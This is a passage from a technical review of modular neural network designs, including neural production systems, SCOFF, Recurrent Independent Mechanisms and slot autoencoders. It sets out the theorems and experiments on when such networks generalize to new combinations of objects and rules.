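In the second stage, suppose the network selects red and the collision rule, with green as the contextual slot. The rule now reads green's new velocity and outputs 2 − 2 = 0, so red keeps its velocity of 2. Both balls now have a velocity of 2, and their combined momentum has doubled. In the third stage, the network applies the free-motion rule to blue and moves it forward by one unit. Blue can be its own contextual slot because the candidates include the primary slot.

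The rule is correct, but the order of the updates causes the error. A trained network could learn to avoid this by keeping the old velocity in a spare part of the slot vector. The parallel version doesn't have this problem because every rule reads the slots as they were at the start. Red's change is 0 − 2 = −2 and green's is 2 − 0 = 2, both correct.

The parallel version makes it harder to keep the rules separate. Each slot gets only one rule per round, but a ball that has just collided also has to move. So either the collision rule must include its own copy of the law of free motion, or the network must run a second round. The sequential version can apply both rules to the same ball, but it needs an extra stage.

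### Updates compared with a dense graph network

The usual alternative is a graph network, such as the one in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019). Its message from slot i to slot j is e(i, j) = f(zᵢ, zⱼ), where f is a small network and zᵢ and zⱼ are the states of the two slots. A second small network, g, computes the change to slot j as g(zⱼ, aⱼ, Σe), where aⱼ is any action applied to that object and Σe is the sum of the messages slot j receives.

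The counts below are for a network with two ordinary rules. For the parallel version, they include the null rule as a third option and cover only the case where no slot takes it.

| Design | Work per time step, three balls | Work per time step, eight balls |
|---|---|---|
| Dense graph network | 6 messages, 3 slot updates | 56 messages, 8 slot updates |
| Production system, parallel | At most 3 slot updates, 18 scores | At most 8 slot updates, 88 scores |
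| Production system, sequential, K = 3 | 3 slot updates, 27 scores | 3 slot updates, 72 scores |

Each message or update requires running a small network, whereas a score only requires multiplying two vectors. The production system therefore saves computation by running fewer networks, but it still scores every possibility before acting on a few. The sequential version scores every rule against every slot at each stage. The parallel version also compares every slot with every other to find contextual slots, which accounts for 64 of the 88 scores with eight balls. The number of these comparisons grows with the square of the number of balls, as does the number of messages in the graph network.

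A network can have sparse interactions without having separate rules. Kipf and colleagues point out that a graph network could connect each object only to its nearest neighbours, which would make computation grow in proportion to the number of objects, but they left this for future work. In *Spatially Structured Recurrent Modules* (Rahaman, Goyal and colleagues, 2020), the network learns a position for each module, and modules that are too far apart cannot communicate. An experiment that compares a production system with a dense graph network therefore changes both the sparsity of the interactions and the number of rules.

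### What the formulas leave to training

A collision rule in a classical production system has a condition that involves two objects, such as "x and y are touching". One figure caption in Didolkar and colleagues describes every rule as being matched to every pair of slots, but the formulas match rules to single slots. The network therefore chooses a rule for the red ball before it uses any information from the green ball's slot. Red's slot must already contain information about the contact, which the encoder might pick up from the neighbouring part of the image. Otherwise, the network has to apply the collision rule to balls that may not be touching, and the rule's small network has to check whether they are. In that case, part of the rule's condition is in the small network, and the rule's embedding does not fully specify when the rule applies.

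The choice of a contextual slot has a similar weakness, because its query comes from the primary slot and not from the rule. Suppose red touches green and a wall at once. The scores for green and the wall are the same whether the network has just picked the rule for balls or the rule for walls, so it may well apply the ball rule to the wall. The network can learn to avoid such mismatches only by making red's state favour both a rule and its matching contextual slot. Each choice has its own random noise, which makes a mismatch more likely when both contacts score highly.

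The number of stages, K, stays the same however many objects appear. If eight balls collide in four pairs, all eight velocities change, but a sequential network with K = 3 can change at most three of them. It may change fewer, because the formulas allow the same slot to be selected more than once. This limit matters when test scenes contain more objects than training scenes. A designer could raise K for those scenes, but the network would then run for more stages than it did in training. The parallel version can change every slot, so it avoids this limit.

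Three balls touching at once are a problem for both versions, because each rule application reads only one contextual slot. The sequential version can handle the contacts in pairs, one after another, if K is large enough. With a single round, the parallel version leaves out one of the two balls touching the middle ball.

### From independent modules to shared rules

Two earlier designs from the same group show which parts of the neural production system were new. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues proposed the older one in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019). They pointed out that if an ordinary recurrent network has to track k completely independent processes, training must set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its internal connections to zero to keep them apart, or five in six for six processes. They built the separation in by dividing the network into modules, each with its own parameters and state.

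At each step, every module's state produces a query, which the network compares with the input and with a null element made of zeros. The network then activates a fixed number of modules, choosing those whose queries give the null element the least weight. Each active module updates its state using its own parameters, while the inactive modules' states stay the same. Each active module then reads from all the others, active or not, through soft attention. The design therefore has application sparsity, but contextual sparsity is optional. Goyal and colleagues mention that the network could limit each module to reading from a few others.

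In this design, each module stores an object's state and also the rules for how that object behaves. If one module tracks the red ball and another tracks the green ball, each has to learn separately how balls bounce, so the network loses the benefit of sharing rules.

In *Object Files and Schemata*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) introduced SCOFF, a model that separates object files from schemata. An object file holds the state of one object, much as a slot does, and a schema is a set of parameters that any object file can use. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, each ghost has its own object file with its position and velocity, but all the ghosts share two schemata, one for normal ghosts and one for scared ones.

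SCOFF chooses a schema for each object file by trying them all. After an object file has gathered its share of the input, the network computes how each schema would update it. It compares each result with the object file's previous state and selects one using the straight-through Gumbel softmax. With eight object files and four schemata, it computes 32 trial updates and discards 24. The neural production system chooses a rule before computing the rule's effect, which takes less computation but means it cannot compare outcomes. Because each schema's score in SCOFF depends on its trial update, training can improve the schemata that are not selected as well as the one that is.

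SCOFF still handles interaction between objects in a separate step. After every object file is updated, each one reads from all the others through soft attention. A schema applies to a single object file, so no schema can represent what happens when one ball hits another. The neural production system moves interaction into the rules, and after encoding, one slot can affect another only through a rule.

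| Design | What holds an object's state | What holds the law of change | How objects interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Independent Mechanisms | A module | The same module | Active modules read from all modules |
| SCOFF | An object file | A shared schema for one object | Every object file reads from all others |
| Neural production system | A slot | A shared rule for a primary and a contextual slot | Through the chosen rule, which reads one contextual slot |

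Comparing SCOFF with independent modules mainly tests the effect of sharing rules between objects. The neural production system differs from SCOFF in that it makes interaction sparse, puts it inside the rules and selects rules differently, so a better score would not show which of these changes was responsible.

In the later *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms*, Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues (2023) argue that using only one contextual slot can be too restrictive, because some interactions involve more than two objects. Their network instead uses attention to compress the states of all the slots, over several recent steps, into one summary vector. It uses this summary and the slot being updated both to choose a mechanism, their term for a rule, and to compute the change. The choice of a collision rule can therefore depend on the other ball.

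The network updates every slot once per step, in a fixed order, so it has no K to set. Later updates can use the changes to earlier slots, but the summary also covers the states from before the step, so red's velocity before the collision is still available when the network updates green. In exchange, Nguyen and colleagues give up strict contextual sparsity. Any slot can influence any update, and only the small size of the summary vector limits how much information gets through.

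## What has been proved about new combinations

Since 2023, several groups have proved that, under stated conditions, a network that fits its training data perfectly must also handle new combinations correctly. These theorems are consistent with Ejaz and Bareinboim's proof that training data can leave unseen arrangements undetermined, because each theorem adds an assumption about how the parts of a scene combine. Most concern still images. A function called the generator turns the objects' states into an image, and a network has to learn that function or its inverse.

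### Nineteen combinations out of a hundred

Suppose every picture shows two objects on a black background. Each object has ten possible states, numbered 0 to 9, and the objects never overlap. The picture is then the pixel-by-pixel sum of two separate pictures, one for each object:

f(a, b) = φ₁(a) + φ₂(b)

Here a and b are the two states. The training data hold the second object in state 0 while the first goes through all ten states, and then hold the first in state 0 while the second does the same. That makes 19 pictures, because the two series share the picture (0, 0). The other 81 follow from them:

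f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0)

For example, the picture for states 7 and 4 is the picture for (7, 0) plus the picture for (0, 4), minus the picture for (0, 0), which removes the unwanted copy of each object in state 0. If a network's output is also a sum of one function per object, it satisfies the same equation, so a network that gets the 19 pictures with at least one object in state 0 right gets all 100 right. A network without that restriction could match the 19 and produce anything for the rest. The fraction of pictures needed falls quickly as the number of objects grows. With six objects, one base picture and nine variations of each object make 55 pictures, which determine all 1,000,000.

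Seeing every state is necessary but not sufficient. Ten pictures in which both objects are in the same state, from (0, 0) to (9, 9), include every state of each object. But they give only the sum φ₁(a) + φ₂(a), so the network cannot separate the two objects' contributions. Nine more pictures in which the second object is one state ahead, from (0, 1) to (8, 9), provide the missing information by linking these pairs, which again brings the total to 19.

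Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023). They write the generator as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

where zₖ is the state of object k, φₖ draws that object, and C combines the drawings. Addition is one possible C. The theorem compares a training distribution P with a test distribution Q and makes these assumptions:

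| Assumption in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The network combines its drawings in the same way as the true generator, though it has to learn the drawings | f̂(z) = C(φ̂₁(z₁), …, φ̂_K(z_K)) |
| Every state of every object in the test appears somewhere in training | supp P(zₖ) = supp Q(zₖ) for every k |
| For each state of an object, the training pictures together reveal every part of its drawing | Σ ∂C/∂φₖ has full rank, summed over training cases with that zₖ |
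| The network's drawings are correct for at least one training combination | φ̂(p₀) = φ(p₀) for some p₀ in supp P |

"Supp" means the set of values that can occur. The functions must also be smooth, and the training combinations must fill a region, such as a band around the diagonal, rather than a thin line. Under these conditions, a network that matches the generator everywhere on P also matches it everywhere on Q.

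To test the theorem, Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw two coloured shapes from their true states. The training combinations formed a cross, much like the 19 cases above. The score was R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a network that always draws the average picture. A monolithic network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations and −0.500 over all combinations. A network of about the same size with one part per object scored 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 over all of them. When the monolithic network trained on a random selection of combinations instead, it scored 0.931 over all combinations, so it had enough capacity for the task.

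The comparison shows how much the right structure can help, but the researchers had built the correct C into the successful network, which gave it a large advantage. The assumptions are also stricter than necessary, since one version of the network violated the full-rank assumption and still scored 0.979 over all combinations.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) includes a small case in which the network also had to learn part of the combining function. The target was χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)], with all three functions unknown. For a bell-shaped target, a network with a separate channel for each input learned the two quadratic functions inside it and generalised far outside its training data. The designers still chose which input went to which channel.

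### Objects that hide or hit each other

Now suppose the second object can pass in front of the first. The 19 pictures show states 1 to 9 of the first object only with the second object in state 0, so any part hidden there never appears. Adding pictures of those nine states with the second object in state 5 raises the total to 28. That is enough if no part is hidden in both positions and the network already has the rule that near objects cover far ones. This is why Wiedemer and colleagues used two fixed settings for the front shape. When they instead trained on combinations so similar that the shapes overlapped heavily, the score over all combinations fell to 0.589.

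Collisions are harder, because the effect of one object on the other is part of what the network has to learn. Suppose a and b are now the positions of two balls, and f is the next velocity of one of them. The balls touch when a = b, and contact adds an amount g:

f(a, b) = φ₁(a) + φ₂(b) + g(a, b)

The 19 training cases include only one contact, at (0, 0). The addition formula subtracts that case, so its predictions for all 81 unseen pairs are too low by g(0, 0). For the nine unseen pairs that touch, the predictions are too low by a further g(a, a). If g can be different for every pair, repeating the 19 cases won't correct these errors, however many times it is done.

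If a shared rule specified when balls touch and added the same amount at every contact, the network could learn that amount from one more case. For instance, the error at (1, 2) would equal the missing amount. Real collisions depend on velocities, so the network would have more to learn, but it could still learn the rule from every contact. As with the shared table of 100 entries, the gain comes from sharing the rule, not from keeping it in a separate module.

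Sharing also helps with the drawings. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that much smaller training sets would be enough if all the component functions were identical. In the additive example with φ₁ = φ₂, the ten cases with the second object in state 0 determine the output for every combination, because f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(b, 0) − f(0, 0).

### When the network has to find the objects

In the shape-drawing experiment, the network received the true states. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) instead studies autoencoders, which start from the image. These networks add a decoder to the slot encoder to turn the slots back into an image.

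As before, every state of every object has to appear in training. The set of training combinations must also be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A diagonal band qualifies, but the cross-shaped set does not. Each pixel may respond to only one object at a time. In symbols, if ∂fₙ/∂zₖ ≠ 0 for pixel n and object k, then ∂fₙ/∂zⱼ = 0 for every other object j. A further condition makes the parts of one object share information, so that the network cannot split the object between two slots. Finally, the decoder must be additive:

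f̂(ẑ) = φ₁(ẑ₁) + … + φ_K(ẑ_K)

Under these conditions, a decoder that reconstructs the training images perfectly, with each pixel responding to one slot, also renders new combinations correctly. The encoder can still fail on new combinations because it hasn't been trained on images of them. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore use the decoder to produce such images. They mix slots from two training images to form a new set z′, render it with the decoder f̂, and train the encoder ĝ to recover the slots by reducing ‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖². If this error and the reconstruction error both reach zero, the theorem guarantees that the network finds the right slots for every combination.

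They then applied the conditions one at a time to Slot Attention, a widely used slot encoder, on images of two shapes that never overlapped. Every version scored 0.99 on familiar combinations.

| Version of Slot Attention | Slots, new combinations (R²) | Reconstruction, new combinations (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also trained on mixed slots | 0.92 | 0.79 |
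| Also with fixed starting values for the slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder made almost no difference by itself, and most of the improvement came from changes to the encoder. The encoder also matters for the neural production system, because its rules cannot correct a prediction if the slot encoder has represented an unfamiliar scene wrongly. The results also show that slots are not enough for recombination, since the standard version had them too.

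Wiedemer and colleagues accept that additivity is restrictive because it prevents slots from interacting while the decoder generates the image. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) adds that additive decoders don't scale to complex scenes and don't suit attributes that affect the whole image.

### Allowing simple interactions

A weaker assumption lets objects interact as long as the interaction has a simple form. Suppose the interaction term in the two-object example is g(a, b) = c × a × b, with one unknown number c. In all 19 training cases a or b is 0, so the term vanishes and the data contain no information about c. Adding the case (1, 1) is enough to find it:

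c = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The remaining 80 combinations then follow, provided that the network has one case away from the cross and the information that the interaction is a product.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, turned this idea into a general theory. They start from the observation that a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half cannot move without its back half. They propose that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do, and they grade the complexity by its order:

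- At order 0, two slots never affect the same pixel.
- At order 1, they may affect the same pixel, but neither changes the way the pixel depends on the other, so ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 for numbers zᵢ and zⱼ in different slots.
- At order 2, this second derivative may be non-zero, but every third derivative that involves both slots is zero.

They prove that a generator with interactions of at most order n between slots has the form

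f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ) + Σ c_α z^α

The first sum has one unrestricted function per slot. The second is a polynomial of degree at most n that multiplies numbers from different slots. For orders 0 and 1, the polynomial disappears and the generator is additive. For order 2, the polynomial contains products of two numbers, such as c × a × b.

The theorem on recombination covers orders 0, 1 and 2, and Brady and colleagues conjecture that it extends to higher orders. The training combinations must fill a region, and the limit on interactions must hold everywhere for both the generator and the network, including on unseen combinations. If the network has separated the objects correctly on the training region, it handles every recombination of the states it has seen. The proof works because the values of a polynomial of known degree in a small region determine it everywhere. The same asymmetry also helps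 the network to separate the objects, because splitting one object between two slots would require a more complex interaction between them than the decoder allows.

In this theory, an interaction can be simple without being sparse, because every object may interact with every other as long as the terms are low-degree polynomials. Collisions involve few objects at a time, but they are not simple in this sense because they begin abruptly on contact, which no low-degree polynomial can reproduce. Occlusion generally falls outside order 2 as well, because one object's outline switches the other's pixels on and off. The theorem therefore supports limiting how objects interact, but it gives no particular support to contextual sparsity.

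Brady and colleagues' own experiments tested whether a network separated objects, but not whether it handled new combinations. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question. It describes the same class of generators as the largest for which anyone has proved recombination possible, and shows that the required bias is much easier to give to a decoder than to an encoder. The constraint on a decoder has the same form for all slots and combinations, while the constraint on an encoder depends on the geometry of the set of possible images, including images absent from its training data.

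The tests used realistic synthetic pictures of animals. Encoders trained from scratch got nearly every familiar combination right. On unseen pairings of animal and background, the best scored 7.9%, and on unseen pairings of animal and texture, they scored between 53% and 65%. They scored at least 95.9% on unseen pairs of animals, but the animals in those pictures never overlapped, so the task was close to the order-0 case. Training the encoder on images made from mixed slots improved the results on backgrounds, as did adjusting each test image's slots until the decoder reproduced the image. Encoders pretrained on very large image collections also did much better, so more data partly compensated for the missing structure.

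### Recovering modules from examples

Similar theorems exist for modules. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, studied a "teacher" network that has M modules, each a set of parameters Θ⁽ᵐ⁾. Each task uses a few modules and adds up their parameters with weights z⁽ᵐ⁾:

W(z) = Σ z⁽ᵐ⁾Θ⁽ᵐ⁾, and the output is aᵀψ(W(z)x)

The input is x, ψ is a fixed nonlinear function, and a is a set of output weights that all tasks share. A "student" network with the same design as the teacher is given inputs and outputs for each task, but not the modules or the weights z. Schug and colleagues proved that the student can solve every combination of modules if it fits the training tasks perfectly and three main conditions hold. Every module must appear in at least one training task, shared modules must link all the tasks, and the student must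 have no more modules or hidden units than the teacher.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose the training tasks combine six modules in the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Training covers every module, but the student may still fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. Its hidden units may be in one order for modules 1 to 3 and in another for modules 4 to 6, so that adding parameters from the two groups together produces nonsense. Including tasks that combine 3 and 4 removes the problem. The ten pictures with both objects in the same state had the same defect, because nothing linked one picture to the next.

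With unlimited examples of each task, 15 tasks are enough if they include three randomly chosen weightings of each of the five linked pairs. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

The guarantee has two limits. First, the student uses examples of each new task to work out the weights, whereas a neural production system has to choose the right rule for a new scene without such examples. Second, the student recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation, so each of its modules may be a mixture of several true ones. It can therefore handle new combinations perfectly without any specialisation, so good performance on them is not evidence that the modules have specialised.

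In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues' modular networks did well on held-out combinations, while two monolithic methods failed. As the theory predicts, the modular networks also failed when every training task used only one module, because nothing linked the tasks. A little spare capacity helped training, but a lot made recombination worse. Schug and colleagues cannot guarantee that gradient descent will find the modular solution, even when it is the best one available.

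*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies the same two-stage approach, identifying modules and then combining them, to reasoning in language models. Its theorem gives sufficient conditions for recovering both the skills and the routing mechanisms that select and reuse intermediate results. Schug and colleagues' theorem does not include this kind of routing.

### Why shared layers mix things up

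In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) examined what gradient descent learns in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their networks were linear, so each layer only multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results. In one example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour. The input describes these three features and gives each object a unique label. The output has two parts: turns that depend on the features, and a memorised behaviour unique to each object.

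A network can predict the turns from either the features or the labels, but only the features help with an object it has not seen. Three suitable objects are enough to learn the link between features and turns. Three objects picked at random are suitable 57% of the time, and four picked at random include a suitable three 91% of the time. The network has to see all eight objects to learn the whole mapping, including the labels and memorised behaviours.

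Jarvis and colleagues proved that a dense network, in which all inputs and outputs share the same hidden layer, never learns a purely feature-based rule for any dataset of this family. Training strengthens the links from features to turns and from labels to turns together, because both depend on the same pattern in the data. Giving the two kinds of output separate modules removes some of the interference, but a module that still receives the labels as input will use them. Only a network that separates both inputs and outputs learns the systematic rule.

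The designer has to supply that separation, so the proof explains why a correct separation helps but doesn't show that a network can discover one. The proof also concerns what linear networks learn and does not cover what monolithic networks can represent. Later work proved that monolithic networks can represent compositional tasks compactly.

A test with nonlinear networks gave a similar result. The networks saw three handwritten digits side by side and had to report each digit separately, as well as the whole number from 0 to 999, which was treated as one of 1,000 unrelated labels. When the two outputs shared layers, learning the whole-number labels interfered with learning the digits. Giving each output its own layers was enough for the network to identify the digits in new images almost perfectly.

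### How much data modules can save

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, asked how the amount of training data must grow with m, the number of dimensions in which the input varies. Their modular network has K modules, and each receives only a small summary of the input:

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) × Σⱼ ŷⱼ(Ûⱼᵀx)

The matrix Ûⱼ reduces x from m dimensions to a small number, b. If the target function has the same form, the number of examples needed to reach a given error doesn't depend on m. For a monolithic network, that number grows exponentially with m.

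These results rest on strong assumptions. The analysis treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters. It also assumes that the number of important directions in the target function grows exponentially with m. Earlier research supports this assumption, which is the main source of the exponential growth in the results. For a module, b replaces m in the same formula. The theorem also averages over test cases from the training distribution, so it concerns efficient learning and does not guarantee performance on an out-of-distribution test.

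This advantage was hard to obtain in practice. In the main experimental task, the target was a sum of sine waves, each varying along one direction in the input. A modular network trained from a random start needed more data than a monolithic one, even though its design matched the task. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to modular networks being difficult to optimise. They then developed a method that sets the initial Ûⱼ before ordinary training by searching for directions along which small weights are enough to fit the data. With this start, the modules lined up with the true directions, and the network did better than both the monolithic network and the randomly started modular one. However, the amount of data it needed still grew with m, contrary to the theory.

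The ordinary modular network did better than the monolithic one in a variant where each wave depended on the distance from a point. The test error was 1.302 for the monolithic network, 0.555 for the ordinary modular network and 0.393 for the modular network with the improved start. Modular structure can therefore help without special training, but a correct modular design doesn't guarantee an improvement.

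### From pictures to motion

None of these theorems covers a network that learns the rules of motion from video. In a picture, the designer may know how the parts combine, for example that near objects cover far ones. When balls collide, the combining function is the collision law, which is what the network is supposed to learn. In the module theorems, Schug and colleagues work out the mixture of modules from examples of each new task, and Boopathy and colleagues add up the outputs of all the modules, so neither analysis includes choosing a single rule for a pair of objects.

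The guarantees are also limited to recombination and do not cover extrapolation. The theorems about objects require every state to appear in training, so they do not apply to a ball that moves faster than any in the training data. They also assume a fixed number of slots. Schug and colleagues found that accuracy fell when a test task combined more modules than any training task had.

The guarantees for new combinations assume a perfect fit to the training data. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open how a small training error would affect the error on new combinations. Over a long rollout, such errors would also compound.

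## Experiments on tasks whose true rules are known

None of these theorems guarantees that training will find the right division into rules. To test whether it does, researchers generate data from rules they chose and check which module handles which rule. Separate modules help a good deal when the experimenter assigns each one to a true rule, but much less when training has to find the assignment, and this gap widens with the number of rules.

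### A task with up to 32 rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest task, a computer generates each example as follows:

c ~ U{1, …, R}

x₁, x₂ ~ N(0, 1)

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

The data-generating process picks one of R rules with equal probability, draws two numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes their weighted sum, y, using that rule's coefficients, α and β. For example, if rule 3 has α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 1 and 4 give y = −2. The network has to predict y or, in a second version, only its sign. Mittal and colleagues also generated sequences in which each item can follow a different rule, and used them to train recurrent and attention-based networks.

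The experiments compared four designs with roughly the same total number of parameters. The modular designs had as many modules as there were rules, and their prediction was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, ŷ = Σ pₘŷₘ.

| Design | What sets the weights pₘ |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because there is only one network |
| Modular | Scores that the modules compute from the inputs and the rule label |
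| Modular, label only | A learned function of the rule label |
| Assigned modules | The experimenter, who gives each rule its own module |

Every network receives the rule label c, so none has to infer which rule applies. This makes the task easier than learning from video, where collisions are not labelled. Training data are also unlimited, because each step uses new examples. Mittal and colleagues proved that, with enough capacity, a monolithic network can compute anything the assigned modules can. Differences between the designs' results therefore mostly reflect what the networks learn in training.

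### Measuring collapse and alignment

Suppose a trained network has three rules and three modules, with the average weights below. The numbers are invented.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Rule 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rule 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average use, p(m) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Module 1 covers two rules and module 2 does very little. One measure of collapse looks at the least-used module:

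C = 1 − R × min p(m)

Here C is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. It would be 0 if all three modules were used equally and 1 if one of them was never used. A companion measure accounts for under-use across all the modules.

Alignment measures how far the table is from a perfect one-to-one match, in which every row and column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The nearest perfect match pairs each rule with the module of the same number. The absolute differences from it add up to 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.4, which Mittal and colleagues then rescale. A lower score is better, and zero means perfect specialisation.

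Both measures are necessary because a network can avoid collapse without specialising. If every weight in the table were one third, C would be 0 because all the modules would be equally busy, but the distance from the nearest match would rise to 4.

### What the networks learned

Assigned modules had the lowest error in most comparisons and learned faster. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules. This is good evidence that separate rules can help, because the simplest task contains no objects or sparse interactions that could explain the difference.

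Modular networks trained end to end, learning the modules and the weights together from prediction errors, generally beat monolithic networks, but often by a small margin. With only a few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well or sometimes better. Collapse and poor alignment both worsened as the number of rules grew.

The problem arises partly because the weights can depend on the wrong information. In the ordinary modular design, a module might become active whenever x₁ is large, regardless of the rule. Basing the weights on the rule label alone lowered the error, but it improved specialisation only marginally, and collapse still increased with the number of rules. This failure is surprising because the network only had to match R labels to R modules.

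More rules make this harder, possibly because some of them are more likely to share a module at the start of training. If each rule started with a module picked at random, from as many modules as there are rules, the chance that no two rules shared a module would be 50% with two rules, 9% with four, and less than one in a trillion with 32. Training doesn't assign modules at random, but it may well start with several rules sharing a module, and it then has to separate them. A module that already handles two rules fairly well leaves little error to drive the separation.

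The study has several limitations, most of which Mittal and colleagues point out. They did not tune the training settings for each design. They blended the modules' outputs and did not test the hard selection that a neural production system uses, so collapse could be more or less severe with hard selection. The number of modules always matched the number of rules, a number that a designer would not normally know.

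The out-of-distribution tests were also mild. One doubled the variance of the inputs, which still left about 97% of them between −3 and 3, the range that contained 99.7% of the training inputs. The other changed the sequence length, for example from 10 items to 30. Both tested extrapolation, and the results often closely tracked those on familiar data. Mittal and colleagues never withheld particular combinations of rules, so the study provides no direct evidence about recombination.

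### The neural production system on two small tasks

Didolkar and colleagues got a cleaner division with four rules. In their first task, the network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and an instruction to shift it up or down, or to rotate it left or right. Over 20,000 examples, the network always used a separate rule for each operation. However, the instruction is one of the network's two slots, so choosing a rule means matching four labels to four rules. Mittal and colleagues' label-only design had much the same problem, with up to 32 labels.

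The second task removes the label. Each example contains two points, and the computer changes one of them by adding or subtracting the other's x or y coordinate. If the points are (3, 5) and (2, 1), adding x coordinates turns the first into (5, 5). The network has to choose a rule, the point to change and the point to use as context. Didolkar and colleagues compared the neural production system with a network that made these choices using a more conventional router and had four times as many parameters. The neural production system learned a separate rule for each operation. Its mean squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the other network, which mixed the operations up.

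The selector in both networks receives the correct output as well as the input. In the example, the first x coordinate rises from 3 to 5, which is enough to identify the operation. The selector needs the output because the computer picks the operation at random and nothing in the original points reveals it. The rule's own small network receives only the original points, so it cannot copy the answer. But because the selector receives the output, the task tests whether a network can sort completed changes into types, whereas a network that predicts the motion of balls has to choose its rule before it receives the next frame.

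Didolkar and colleagues also gave the system five rules for the same four operations. The counts show how often it used each rule.

| Operation | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add x | 360 | 99 | 45 | 13 | 0 |
| Subtract x | 0 | 482 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtract y | 0 | 39 | 453 | 2 | 0 |
| Add y | 0 | 57 | 15 | 99 | 335 |

They conclude that the system mostly uses four of the rules, and rule 4 does account for only 115 of the 2,000 choices. But the operations are only partly separated between rules. Subtracting x almost always uses rule 2, but adding y uses its main rule just 66% of the time, and 195 of the 677 uses of rule 2 are for other operations. Some of these choices may do little harm, because adding a number close to zero gives nearly the same result as subtracting it. Even so, the separation was perfect with exactly four rules and became partial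 with one extra, and the right number is rarely known in advance.

### How the modules are connected

A network can have suitable modules and still fail because it connects them wrongly. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a test that withholds combinations from training. Each image contains five letters or digits, and the network answers a question such as "Is A left of B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each left-hand character with only one right-hand character. Training therefore covers 144 questions, each with thousands of images, and the test uses the other 4,896.

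The successful design was a neural module network, which builds a small network for each question out of modules. Here it used three modules, one for each character and one for the relation. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in two ways:

- In the tree layout, the modules for A and B each look at the image separately, and the relation module combines their results.
- In the chain layout, the module for A looks at the image and passes its result to the module for B, which passes its own result to the relation module.

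The tree answered nearly all the unseen questions correctly, while the chain did barely better than guessing, although it had little difficulty when training included every question. One likely reason for the chain's failure on unseen questions is that its module for B always works on a result that A has already altered. If B has appeared with only one partner, training does not force the module to recognise B after any other character.

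MAC and FiLM, two general-purpose networks for visual questions, had error rates of 13.7% and 34.7% respectively on the unseen questions. When trained on all the questions, both had error rates below 1%. MAC's 13.7% is an average over 15 training runs that varied widely, and 3 of them had error rates of about 0.5%. In those 3 runs, separate parts of the network had learned to focus on the first and second characters, much as in the tree.

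Bahdanau and colleagues also tried two kinds of module. One had separate weights for each word, and the other used the same main weights for all words and let the word adjust their effect. Both succeeded in the tree and failed in the chain, so separate weights did not make the difference in this test. The network needed to process each object independently before relating the two, which is closer to the argument for representing objects than to the argument for separate rules.

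The network then had to learn which layout to use, starting from different probabilities of choosing the tree. The table gives the results for the hardest version, averaged over five runs.

| Starting probability of the tree | Separate weights: final probability, error | Shared weights: final probability, error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08, 31.9% | 0.00, 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.56, 1.6% | 0.94, 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.96, 0.2% | 1.00, 0.4% |

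When the tree started as the less likely of the two layouts, training did not find it. Both layouts can fit the training questions, so the training error does little to make the network switch. Bahdanau and colleagues regard even a 10% starting probability as lucky, because a realistic task would have far more than two possible layouts.

In another experiment, they fixed the tree and let the network learn which word should control which module, a form of binding. The average error was 27.2% with one partner per character, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. With two partners, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect and one failed badly. Going from one partner to two doubled the training questions from 144 to 288, still under 6% of the total, and gave most of the improvement that the hand-built binding had given.

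In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) gave networks the correct layout and varied how many tasks each module handled. The images showed digits that differed in identity, colour, size and lighting, with 450 possible combinations. The networks that did best on new combinations generally had one module for each group of related tasks, such as all the questions about colour, rather than one for each operation. Dividing the image encoder this way mattered most, though earlier designs had rarely done so.

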